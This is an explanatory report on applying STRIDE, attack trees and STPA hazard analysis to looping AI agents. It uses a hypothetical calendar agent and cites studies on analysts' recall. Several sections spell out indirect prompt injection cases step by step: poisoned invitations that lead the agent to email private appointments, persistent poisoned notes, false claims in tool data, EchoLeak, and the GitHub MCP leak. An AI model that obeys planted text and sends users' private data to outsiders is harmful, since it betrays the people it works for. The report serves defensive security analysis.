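# Threat modelling for AI agents that plan, use tools and act on feedback

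## What is an agent loop, and what do threat modelling and hazard analysis ask about a system?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and allowed to decide which of them to call and when to stop. The tools may search the web, read a mailbox, run code or change a database. The agent chooses its next operation based on text it has just read. Engineers can study what could go wrong in such a system using two methods that are older than language-model agents. Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, produces a structured account of what someone could attack in a system, who might do it, how, and what would prevent it. In hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, analysts look for the states of an aircraft, a chemical plant or a car that can end in injury or damage.

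### From a single reply to a loop

The simplest program built on a language model answers once. For example, a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, the program passes the text to the model, and the model returns a translation. If the letter contains a false statement, the translation will too, but nothing further happens until a person reads it and decides what to do.

An agent acts on what it gets back. It searches for trains, reads the timetable that the search returns, and books a seat on the strength of that timetable. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe the cycle in words: in each pass the model plans and decides whether to call a tool, and the result of any call feeds into the next pass. A compact notation for it comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early method for getting language models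 to alternate between reasoning and tool use. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. It chooses the action from its context cₜ, the text that the model reads at that moment:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Yao and colleagues write the rule for choosing as π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of each possible action when the context is cₜ. The tool then returns a new observation, and the surrounding program appends both the action and its result:

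cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The first observation, o₁, contains the user's request and any standing instructions. The translation program stops after a₁. In an agent, the result of the first call, o₂, is included in c₂ and every later context, so it can influence every later call. In a run of n calls, the observation oₖ can directly influence n − k + 1 of them. With ten calls, for example, the first tool result can affect the nine that follow. A developer may delete old results to keep the context short, which ends their direct influence. However, the calls that the model made because of those results stay in the record, and the effects of those calls on the outside world remain.

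The model's own reasoning also enters the context. Yao and colleagues let the model write "thoughts", which call no tool and so return no observation, and the program appends them to the context. The model therefore reads its earlier plans again at later steps.

In one of their experiments, the agent answered questions that required facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. It could retrieve the opening sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given string, or submit an answer and end the task. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the failures that the researchers labelled by hand. They observed that these results disrupted the model's reasoning and made it hard for the model to recover. Because the model dates from 2022, the percentage is weak evidence about current systems. But the same mechanism exists in any agent that reads its own tool results.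 A poor result makes the agent's later choices worse, even without an attacker.

A *step* is one pass of the loop, in which the model reads its context, makes a tool call and receives the result. A *run* is all the steps taken for one task, from the request to the stop. Papers often call it a trajectory. The model normally decides when to stop, but the program around it can also enforce a *bound*, which is a limit on steps, time, money or actions. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on the Wikipedia questions and then fell back on a method without tools.

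### Runs that share stored state

An agent normally loses its context when a run ends, but many agents keep some *persistent state* for later runs, such as a memory, a set of files, a schedule or a list of unfinished tasks. A series of runs that share this state forms an *outer loop*. Often, a person doesn't start each run. A timer, an incoming message or another program can start the next one instead.

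Let mᵢ be what run i leaves in storage. Run i + 1 then either starts with both mᵢ and the new request in its context, or reads mᵢ through a tool call a few steps in. Something the agent read in the first run can therefore influence the fifth, if some trace of it reached storage and each later run either kept the trace or acted on it.

The AI company Anthropic describes an outer loop of this kind for writing software. One agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then worked through them one feature at a time, and at the end of each session it left files that gave the next session its context. The task list and the files carry over between sessions, and someone who inspected a single session would see only what that session read and wrote.

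In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a proposal for securing agents that administer server clusters, Narasimha (2026) identifies three properties of agents that matter for security. First, tool results re-enter the context. Second, the agent chooses its tools and their arguments as it runs, so no one can read the order of operations from the code beforehand. Third, agents increasingly carry memory across sessions, so one piece of planted text can persist.

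### Diagrams, checklists and trees

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article from Microsoft by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, defines threat modelling as the methodical review of a system's design to discover and correct security problems. The review starts from a *data flow diagram*, which shows a system's outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The article's example is a fictional company, Fabrikam, which collects accounting files from its sales force. In the diagram of its system, the salespeople are outside parties, the programs that collect and analyse the files are processes, the database of results is a data store, and arrows show the movement of data.

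The analyst also draws *trust boundaries* on the diagram, which are lines that data or commands cross when they pass between parties with different privileges or reliability. Fabrikam's boundary runs between the salespeople's laptops and the company's server, because an attacker who controls a laptop can bypass Fabrikam's software and send the server anything.

The analyst then works through a checklist for each part of the drawing. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) listed six types of threat for Microsoft's development teams, with initials that spell *STRIDE*. Each type of threat violates a property that a secure system should have.

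| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A web page imitates a login screen and collects the passwords that people type into it. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters data on its way across a network. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes sensitive files, and without a log nobody can prove who did it. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic. |
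| Denial of service | Availability | One process takes up all of a server's processor time. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A missing check lets an ordinary user join the administrators' group. |

Some threats apply only to some parts of the diagram. Hernan and colleagues assign all six threats to a process; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to a store or a flow; and spoofing and repudiation to an outside party. The server side of Fabrikam's first diagram has two processes, two stores and three flows, so pairing each part with each threat it faces gives 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 27 questions. An engineer can work through these one at a time and give the network questions to a specialist. This division of labour is a large part of the method's appeal, although Hernan and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a system secure by securing its parts.

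An *attack tree* has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly. These are alternatives, so they go under an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the combination aloud, so these two steps go under an AND node.

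An analyst can also use the tree to calculate the cost of the cheapest attack. Each leaf is assigned a cost, and the analyst works upwards, giving each OR node the cost of its cheapest child and each AND node the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's illustration, which uses invented figures, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If that person is paid enough to raise the required bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, because another branch is now cheaper. Spending more to protect one branch therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack only until it reaches the cost of the next cheapest branch.

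Agents made possible an attack that none of these works covers, *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads and the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built. In one case they hid instructions on a web page. When a user had Bing Chat open beside the page, the chatbot read the hidden text and its behaviour changed. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In an indirect attack, the user is innocent and the attacker may have no access to the conversation.

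Greshake and colleagues attribute the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. A conventional program keeps its code separate from the file it processes, whereas a language model receives the request, the standing instructions and the retrieved web page as text in one context. Any of that text may affect what the model does next. In the notation above, the attacker writes part of some later observation oₖ and leaves o₁ unchanged. Their demonstrations on the systems of early 2023 were qualitative, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

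### Control loops, losses and hazards

Safety engineers have studied loops for much longer, and a thermostat shows the parts. The thermostat is the *controller*. It switches a boiler on or off (the *control action*), the room (the *controlled process*) warms or cools, and a sensor sends back the temperature (the *feedback*). The controller also has a *process model*, which is its estimate of the state of the controlled process. For a simple thermostat, that is just the last reading it received.

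The terms are from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that models a system as controllers, control actions and feedback. They focus much of their attention on accidents where nothing breaks. Suppose a builder mounts the thermostat's sensor directly above a lamp. The sensor correctly reports 22 °C and the thermostat correctly leaves the boiler off, but the rest of the room goes cold.

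Their account of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, has the same structure. Its software was to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft landed, which it detected with sensors in the landing legs. When the legs unfolded, the sensors produced false signals, and the software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The signals were expected behaviour of the legs, but nobody had put them into the software requirements, so checking each component for faults would have missed the problem. In his teaching slides, Thomas (2024) draws a similar case as a control loop, in which a computer disables a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because its process model is wrong.

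Leveson and Thomas begin an analysis with *losses*, outcomes that the stakeholders find unacceptable. Examples are a death, a wrecked vehicle and the loss of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions. For the heated house, burst pipes are a loss, and an indoor temperature below freezing is a hazard because it bursts the pipes if they contain water. Separating the two helps designers focus on what they can control. For example, a nuclear plant's engineers can work to prevent or limit the release of radioactive material, but they can't choose the wind direction.

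The definition of a hazard does not specify its cause. The house may freeze because the boiler failed, because the sensor hangs in the wrong place, because a tenant switched off the heating to save money, or because a burglar cut the power. Leveson and Thomas insist on defining hazards before looking for causes, arguing that analysts who name a cause too early tend to overlook the less obvious ones.

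An agent's loop has the same structure as the thermostat's, with the tool call aₜ as the control action and the result oₜ₊₁ as feedback, so both threat modelling and hazard analysis can be applied to it. Threat modelling usually starts from an adversary, while hazard analysis usually starts from a loss, whatever its cause. Starting from the adversary is useful because, as Hernan and colleagues point out, an attacker can arrange the exact conditions that trigger a flaw, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random. Estimates of how often a flaw would appear by accident therefore don't show how likely it is to appear under attack.

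Threat modelling and hazard analysis differ more in habit than in definition. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system, and their examples include files that a user deletes by mistake. Narasimha's threat model has an entry for harm from model error or a feedback loop with no adversary present. Leveson and Thomas say that their hazard analysis method can be used for cybersecurity as well as safety. In practice, an analyst working from a list of attackers will tend to find attacks, and the definitions alone do little to correct for that.

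### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues work with an agent small enough to examine completely. Its purpose is to resolve scheduling conflicts automatically after each edit to a user's calendar. Fixed rules handle this badly, because a conflict seldom has a single solution: someone may have to postpone a meeting, cancel it or negotiate a new time by email, and the other participants need to hear about the change promptly. The agent has three tools:

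- `list_events` reads out the whole calendar, each entry complete with its details.
- `update_event` changes a single entry, for example its time or its title.
- `send_email` delivers a message to whatever address the model supplies.

The narrow purpose is deliberate. Doshi and colleagues argue that precise safety requirements are difficult even to state for a general-purpose agent, but feasible to state for a single office task.

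In their example, the user enters a medical appointment from noon to one o'clock, and it clashes with a one-hour work meeting with Bob. The agent proposes three o'clock for the meeting and the user agrees. Without that exchange, the run could consist of three steps:

| Step | Tool call | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_events` | All events, with their details |
| 2 | `update_event`, moving the meeting to three o'clock | Confirmation of the change |
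| 3 | `send_email` to Bob | Confirmation that the email went out |

The model writes the email from c₃ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃), where o₁ contains the agent's instructions and the notice of the calendar edit, o₂ is the list of events, and o₃ confirms the change.

This report adds two features for illustration that Doshi and colleagues do not describe. First, outsiders can write event descriptions. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an invitation, the calendar stores it with the sender's description, and `list_events` returns that description along with the rest. Second, the agent keeps a notes file between runs. The program around the model puts the file's text in the context at the start of each run and saves whatever the model adds before it stops, such as a note that Bob prefers afternoons. The notes file is the agent's persistent state, mᵢ in the notation above, and it turns a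 series of separate calendar edits into an outer loop.

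## What does STRIDE find in a looping agent, and what does it miss?

STRIDE starts from a drawing, so an analyst needs a data flow diagram of the calendar agent before asking about threats. The diagram has three outside parties: the user, the people who send invitations, and the people who receive the agent's emails. It also has three processes. The calendar service accepts edits and invitations, the model chooses tool calls, and the agent program between them assembles the context and carries out the calls. The two data stores are the calendar's database and the notes file. Eleven flows connect these parts:

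- The user sends edits to the calendar service, and outsiders send it invitations.
- The calendar service writes to its database and reads from it.
- The agent program sends the calendar service requests to list or change events, and the service returns events, confirmations and notices of edits.
- The agent program sends the context to the model, and the model returns tool calls and notes.
- The agent program reads the notes file and writes to it.
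- The agent program sends emails to recipients.

One trust boundary runs between the outside senders and the calendar service, and another between the agent program and the recipients. If a different company hosts the model, a third runs between the program and the model.

### Going through the six letters

The standard mapping turns this drawing into a list of questions.

| Type of part | Threats to consider | Number in the diagram | Questions |
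|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 3 | 18 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 2 | 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 11 | 33 |

The total is 63. The mapping is a convention that varies between versions. *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) reproduces a chart that also assigns repudiation to stores, but then adds spoofing to flows and moves repudiation there too.

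Each of the six categories yields at least one concrete threat to the calendar agent:

| Threat | Part | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Outside sender | Someone sends an invitation in the name of Bob's manager, and the agent moves other meetings to make room for it. |
| Tampering | Calendar database | A sender revises the description of an event that the user accepted last week, adding instructions addressed to the model. |
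| Repudiation | Agent program | A meeting moves to another day. The calendar logs every change under the user's account, so nobody can tell whether the user or the agent moved it. |
| Information disclosure | Flow to email recipients | The agent tells Bob that their meeting has moved because of a medical appointment. |
| Denial of service | Model | A sender fills the calendar with invitations until `list_events` returns more text than the model can read. |
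| Elevation of privilege | Agent program | A sender, who may only propose events, gets the agent to change the user's other events. |

These findings are useful. A developer who looks only for bugs could easily overlook the disclosing email, because it requires no attacker and no software fault. The question about disclosure also suggests a remedy, which is to have `list_events` return times without details. The tampered description is a case of indirect prompt injection, but an analyst will recognise it only if they already know of that attack, because it is not named in any of the six categories.

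*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats and defences, applies STRIDE to language-model systems more widely. It adapts the meaning of each letter and gives each risk a severity score. One risk is token wasting, in which an attacker runs up a system's use of the model. The review scores this risk higher when the attacker needs no privileges than when the attacker needs high ones. The calendar agent is closer to the higher-scored case, because anyone with the user's address can send an invitation.

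There is also some evidence that STRIDE helps people write better security requirements. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) compared the requirements that four student teams wrote before and after a STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, although the assignment explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, their requirements covered hard-to-guess credentials, expiring sessions, and ways for the system to prove its identity to customers. The researchers treat these observations as preliminary because there were only four teams.

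### What the arrows leave out

The data flow diagrams used with STRIDE can contain cycles. The calendar agent's diagram has one, since the program sends the context to the model and the model returns a tool call. Critics' common objection that STRIDE assumes a linear path, in which data enters a system, passes through it and leaves, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

The security architect Christian Schneider makes a better version of the objection in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026). He argues that threat modelling by component treats attacks as isolated events, whereas attackers run campaigns that build on earlier steps. *ASTRIDE* (2025) and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* also find plain STRIDE inadequate for agents and propose extensions.

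The arrows in a diagram show which calls an agent can make, but not the order of the calls in a run or how often each is repeated. With three tools, there are 3ⁿ possible sequences of n calls, so the same diagram represents 27 sequences of three calls and 59,049 sequences of ten.

Their consequences can be very different. Only an email that the agent sends after its first call to `list_events` can contain details from that list. The arrow to the recipients also looks the same whether the agent sends one email or four hundred.

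The diagram shows only part of the state the agent accumulates. One arrow represents the context at every step, although c₃ contains everything in c₁ plus the results of two calls. The notes file appears as a store, so an analyst will ask who could tamper with it, but the diagram does not show that a note from Monday's run enters the context of Friday's.

The diagram also omits how data affects the agent's next step. In the calendar agent, an event description can influence whether the next call changes an event or sends an email, and who receives that email. The arrow to the recipients doesn't show that an outside sender may have chosen the address.

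*Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) came close to this last point before language-model agents were in common use. It identifies four kinds of information that data flow diagrams represent badly: security concepts, the data itself, dependencies on lower technical layers, and deployment. On the data itself, it observes that the notation does not distinguish data a system treats as data from data it treats as code. One of its examples is SQL injection, in which a database executes text from an untrusted source as part of a command.

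They also point out that two flows with different labels may carry the same data. In the calendar agent, the sender's text first appears as an "invitation", then among the "events", and finally in the "context". It crosses the boundary around the calendar service only once, so a reader could assume the later flows are trustworthy. Sion and colleagues do not include order or repetition in their list of four shortcomings. The argument that the notation also omits these two comes from reasoning about the notation, not from an experiment.

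Trust boundaries are ambiguous. According to Sion and colleagues, analysts use them to mark a change of privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, or which machines share a network. A post on threat modelling specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, recommended their paper and asked readers what a trust boundary meant to them.

Richer diagrams can fill some of these gaps. *xDECAF* (2026) presents an editor that lets analysts label a data flow diagram and write constraints for the software to check. It comes with more than 20 example models, each with a list of the violations the checks should find. But Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, warn that enriching the diagrams threatens the simplicity that makes people willing to use them.

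### A harmful run made of permitted calls

Suppose an outsider invites the user to a "supplier review" that clashes with another meeting. The description asks whoever reschedules the review to send the organiser the user's appointments for the week, so that everyone can find a convenient time. The run could then proceed as follows:

| Step | Tool call | Why the call is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_events` | The agent has to read the calendar to do its job. |
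| 2 | `update_event`, moving the review to Thursday | The agent may move events. |
| 3 | `send_email` to the organiser, listing the week's appointments | The agent may email the participants in an event, and the organiser is one. |

At the end of the run, the attacker knows about the medical appointment. A rule that restricts emails to an event's participants would not have prevented this, because the attacker became a participant by sending the invitation. The harm comes from the combination of calls. Step 1 put private details and the attacker's request into the same context, and step 3 sent the details out in response to the request.

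The list of 63 questions includes information disclosure on the flow to recipients. An analyst could answer that question by encrypting the email or checking the address, and would then consider it closed, but neither measure stops the run.

Schneider's example of this pattern is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot to summarise recent mail, Copilot wrote a reply containing an image address with private text in it. When the browser requested the image, it sent the text to the attacker.

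Schneider imagines a review in which the email intake, the retrieval system, the model and the tool connectors each pass. He is not reporting how Microsoft assessed the product. A diagram that included the browser's requests for images might have revealed the problem, because it would have shown a flow to an outside party, and a STRIDE review checks every flow for disclosure.

### Unrolling the loop

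Defenders of STRIDE can reply that it is only a set of prompts for analysts, who can apply it to a sequence. Schneider accepts this and writes that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant when analysts apply STRIDE to each component, but not when they apply it to the attack path. In his conference slides, *Every Component Passed Review* (2026), he presents his method as an addition to STRIDE, which he says still works for individual components.

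To apply STRIDE to a sequence, the analyst can *unroll* the loop by drawing a new copy of the model and the agent program for every step. The arrow into the third copy of the model is then labelled c₃, and the analyst can trace what c₃ contains back to step 1. The analyst can also ask a more specific question about disclosure, namely which of the things the model has read so far may leave in this email.

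This takes a lot of work. Each step adds two processes and about four flows (the context, the model's call, the request to the tool and the result), which gives 2 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 24 questions. A ten-step run therefore produces about 240 questions, which cover only one of the 59,049 possible sequences of tools. If the model decides when to stop, the diagram also has no fixed end unless the surrounding program enforces a limit.

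In the first two years of a study by Scandariato and colleagues, student teams took an average of 33 minutes to identify each correct threat, excluding write-up time. The researchers estimated that one analyst working exhaustively would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram, which had 7 parts, and up to 26 days for the largest, which had 26 parts. At about a day per part, each unrolled step, with its six parts, would add about six days. An experienced analyst would presumably be faster.

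The student teams avoided most of this work through *reduction*, a shortcut that STRIDE's documentation recommends. An analyst may treat two or more parts of the same type as one, because the same threats apply to each. In an unrolled loop, reduction would merge the copies of the model into a single process and restore the original diagram. The analyst has to keep the copies separate because each has received different input.

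Examining ordered pairs of tools takes less work. The calendar agent has nine such pairs, and one of them, `list_events` followed by `send_email`, leads to the harmful run above. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, so an agent with 50 tools has 2,500. Checking pairs also misses any harm that needs three calls or depends on a note left by an earlier run.

The analyst could instead start with the assets that most need protection. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared standard STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify valuable assets and then concentrate on the critical parts of the architecture. Participants who used eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. For the calendar agent, the analyst might unroll only the sequences in which private event details could reach an email. The result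 then depends on choosing the right assets and sequences.

### How much analysts miss, and whether diagrams help

Analysts overlook many threats even in systems without a loop. In the main part of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (*precision*), and the team found 36% of the threats that applied (*recall*). A year later, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with authentication and access controls. Their average precision was 76% and their average recall was 31%.

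Teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. Teams overlooked more threats in denial of service than in any other category. This may matter for agents, because a loop gives an attacker many chances to consume time and money.

Whether a threat counts as missed depends on what a team's results are compared with. Scandariato and colleagues counted as missed any applicable entry in STRIDE's own catalogue of threats for which a team gave no example. This method could not count threats outside the catalogue, which predates indirect prompt injection. The recall figures therefore measure how thoroughly students used STRIDE, and an agent's threat model could have other gaps that they would not detect. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026)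 notes that researchers have typically compared results with an expert's reference model, and proposes using the known weaknesses of deliberately vulnerable applications instead.

Analysing units slightly larger than single parts may not help much. In *STRIDE per interaction*, the analyst considers a flow together with its source and destination, but this still covers only one pass along that flow. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared this method with the element-by-element one and found no significant difference in precision or in the number of threats found per hour.

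Evidence on the diagrams themselves is mixed. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to tell real threats from invented ones in a list. Some had a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between parts of a system in the order they occur, and others had a data flow diagram as well. The data flow diagram did not significantly affect how well the students did, although they thought more highly of it when they also had the sequence diagram.

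A follow-up experiment, whose design appears in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), tested whether further material would help. Mbaka (2025) reports in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* that participants with some material did no better than those with none, and those with more did no better than those with some. A data flow diagram and advice from a language model were equally useful.

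Diagrams helped considerably in a different kind of task. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024), 24 master's students answered questions about the source code of two applications, such as which service handled authorisation and whether certain connections used encryption. They averaged 6.75 out of 9 with a diagram and 4.79 without one, an improvement of 41%.

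These diagrams were annotated with security features and linked to the relevant code, so they often pointed directly to the answer. These students were looking up facts about a system, whereas the students in Mbaka's experiments were judging whether a threat was real. A diagram of the calendar agent would probably help a newcomer see that the agent can send email. None of these experiments tested whether such a diagram would help anyone foresee a harmful sequence of calls.

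### Newer methods on a company's email system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested threat modelling methods already adapted to AI. Their literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers, which they narrowed to eight methods. They applied three of these, all published in 2024, to a small or medium-sized company's system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

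One method, the AI-as-a-Service framework, lists STRIDE threats for data, models and other groups of assets. ADMIn organises its analysis around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific assets such as prompts to the diagram and partly automates the search for threats. The researchers focused on four processes that use language models, along with their flows, and compared the results with the ten major risks to language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security foundation.

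One of the ten risks did not apply to the system. Of the other nine, all three methods found sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also found prompt injection, but the STRIDE-based framework did not. None of the three found supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation.

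Excessive agency is the closest of these to the calendar agent's problem. It means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires, such as a `send_email` tool that accepts any address. Under STRIDE's elevation of privilege category, an analyst checks whether someone could gain a right that they lack. Here the agent already has the right, so the analyst can do this check correctly and still miss the risk.

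The gaps result partly from how the researchers compared the methods. They counted a risk as found only where the match was clear, so a method may have described a threat in other terms and still show a blank. They also studied only one system, which appears to follow a mostly fixed workflow of validating and processing emails, then producing reports. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on a system whose model selects its own next call.

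Seven members of the company's development team also rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, and each method scored lowest on finding threats that involve people as well as technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another wanted templates and a connection to the team's ticketing system. The developers had read a report on the results but hadn't used the methods, so their ratings of how much effort each would take are first impressions.

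## How does malicious content reach later steps and later runs?

The supplier review invitation did its damage within a single run. The attacker can get more from it if the description also contains an instruction for the agent to remember. For example, the instruction could be to add the review's organiser, who is the attacker, to any meeting that is moved from then on.

### One invitation, two runs

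On Monday the invitation arrives, clashes with another meeting and starts a run. The agent lists the events, moves the review and emails the organiser the week's appointments. Before stopping, it writes a note, in its own words, to add this organiser to rescheduled meetings. On Tuesday the user decides against the review and deletes the invitation.

On Thursday the user enters a dental appointment that clashes with a budget meeting, and a new run starts. The program puts the notes file into the context. In one tool call, the agent moves the budget meeting and adds the attacker as a participant. It then emails every participant about the change. The attacker now has the details of the budget meeting, although the calendar no longer contains anything the attacker wrote.

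| Moment | What the attacker has corrupted | Where a defender could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, the invitation arrives | An event description in the calendar database | In the description, which comes from an outsider and gives directions to whoever manages the calendar |
| Monday, step 1 | The context, c₂ | In the result of `list_events`, before the program appends it |
| Monday, step 3 | The content of an email | In the proposed call, because moving one meeting doesn't require a list of the week's appointments |
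| Monday, end of the run | The notes file, m₁ | In the change to the file, which adds a rule the user never gave |
| Thursday, start of the run | The first observation, o₁ | In the note, if the program recorded where it came from |
| Thursday, step 2 | The budget meeting's list of participants | In the proposed call, which adds a stranger |
| Thursday, step 3 | Nothing new, but private details leave the system | In the email's list of recipients |

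The *entry point* is the description of Monday's invitation. The harm appears in two emails, one sent later in Monday's run and one sent on Thursday. An investigator who starts from Thursday's email will find a run in which the user made an ordinary edit and the agent followed a note in its own file. To reach the entry point, the investigator must trace the note back to Monday's run and then to one `list_events` result.

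The malicious text also becomes harder to detect and trace as the agent processes it. On Monday morning it is in the attacker's words and attached to an outside sender. By the evening it is a paraphrase in a file the agent wrote, so a filter that looks for the attacker's wording may find nothing. An information flow label, a tag that passes from data to whatever is derived from it, could preserve the link to the outside sender.

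Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, describe this kind of spread in general terms. They divide an agent's operation into initialisation, input, memory, decision and execution, and point out that corrupted context or memory is harmful in itself and can also affect later stages. Their proposed defence checks each stage in turn: plugins and settings before the agent starts, incoming text, changes to stored state, the plan against the user's request, and finally the specific call. It also passes suspicions on to later stages, so a defender can consider Monday's description and Monday's note together. Each might look only slightly odd alone, but together they are much stronger evidence of an attack. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to show that the design is feasible.

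### Text that steers later tool choices

Because planted text stays in the context, the call that it changes need not be the next one.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Google's assistant Gemini in which the attacker put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the title entered Gemini's context, and the assistant then produced spam, phishing messages or toxic content. The paper calls this short-term context poisoning because it affects a single session.

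*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyses a variant in which a poisoned calendar event led the assistant to open the video-calling application Zoom after a harmless remark from the user. The attack can recur whenever the user asks about the calendar, but only if the assistant retrieves the event again. Deleting the event should therefore end the attack, whereas the note in the calendar agent's file remains.

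Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to order from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 writes in its product tags that the platform has updated its rating to 4.9. The agent accepts the claim and passes over a restaurant rated 4.5. A guard that checks the order against the user's request approves it, because the order would be correct if the rating were really 4.9. In the calendar agent, a stranger's event description could state that Bob is away on Thursday, and a reviewer looking for commands would find none.

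Their defence screens each tool result before it enters the context, checking whether each part contains the kind of information expected there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. Across six sets of tasks with the model Gemma 4 31B, attackers who revised their text after every failure succeeded in 84.7% of cases without the defence and 2.3% with it. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks either way. However, the screening checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. If an organiser lied about when the supplier is free, the lie would probably pass, because organisers normally make claims of that kind.

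Diverting one call is easier than directing a whole sequence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports results from WASP, a test of web-browsing agents whose models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Planted text diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases, but the attacker's full goal succeeded in at most 17%. WASP's creators called this gap "security by incompetence". This protection is likely to shrink as agents get better at finishing long tasks.

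### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Doshi and colleagues use a 2025 case involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to show how separate calls can combine. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which is either public or private, and anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. The security company Invariant Labs connected an agent to an account through GitHub's official tool server. As Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository, and one of them contained planted instructions. The run then went through three kinds of call:

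1. The agent read the issues, as the user had asked.
2. It read the user's private repositories, which it could do because it worked through the user's account.
3. It proposed a change to the public repository that contained private information, where anyone could read it.

A developer would want the agent to be able to make all of these calls. The heise online press report *Attack via GitHub MCP server* says the attack did not use a bug in the server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the tools worked as designed. The leaked private details included a salary and plans to move abroad, but they belonged to a demonstration account. The case shows that the sequence was possible with Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, but not how often such an attack would succeed or that anyone had used it to steal data.

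In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison calls the general condition the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The calendar agent has all three through `list_events` and `send_email`. The remedy from the STRIDE analysis, having `list_events` return only times, would also keep outsiders' descriptions out of its results, but would make it harder for the agent to judge which meeting matters more.

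Invariant Labs suggested a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares two calls instead of checking each alone, so it would have blocked the demonstration. It would also block legitimate work that needs two repositories. The rule resets each session, so an agent with memory might get around it by reading a private repository in one session, saving a summary, and publishing the summary in the next.

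Longer chains of actions are harder to spot. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an agent operating a desktop computer installed a web application, changed how the computer handled a type of file, and clicked on a downloaded file. Together these actions let an attacker run code on the machine, although a filter that checked each action separately would have flagged none of them. Doshi and colleagues compare such failures to *feature interactions* in conventional software, where individually safe features conflict when they operate together.

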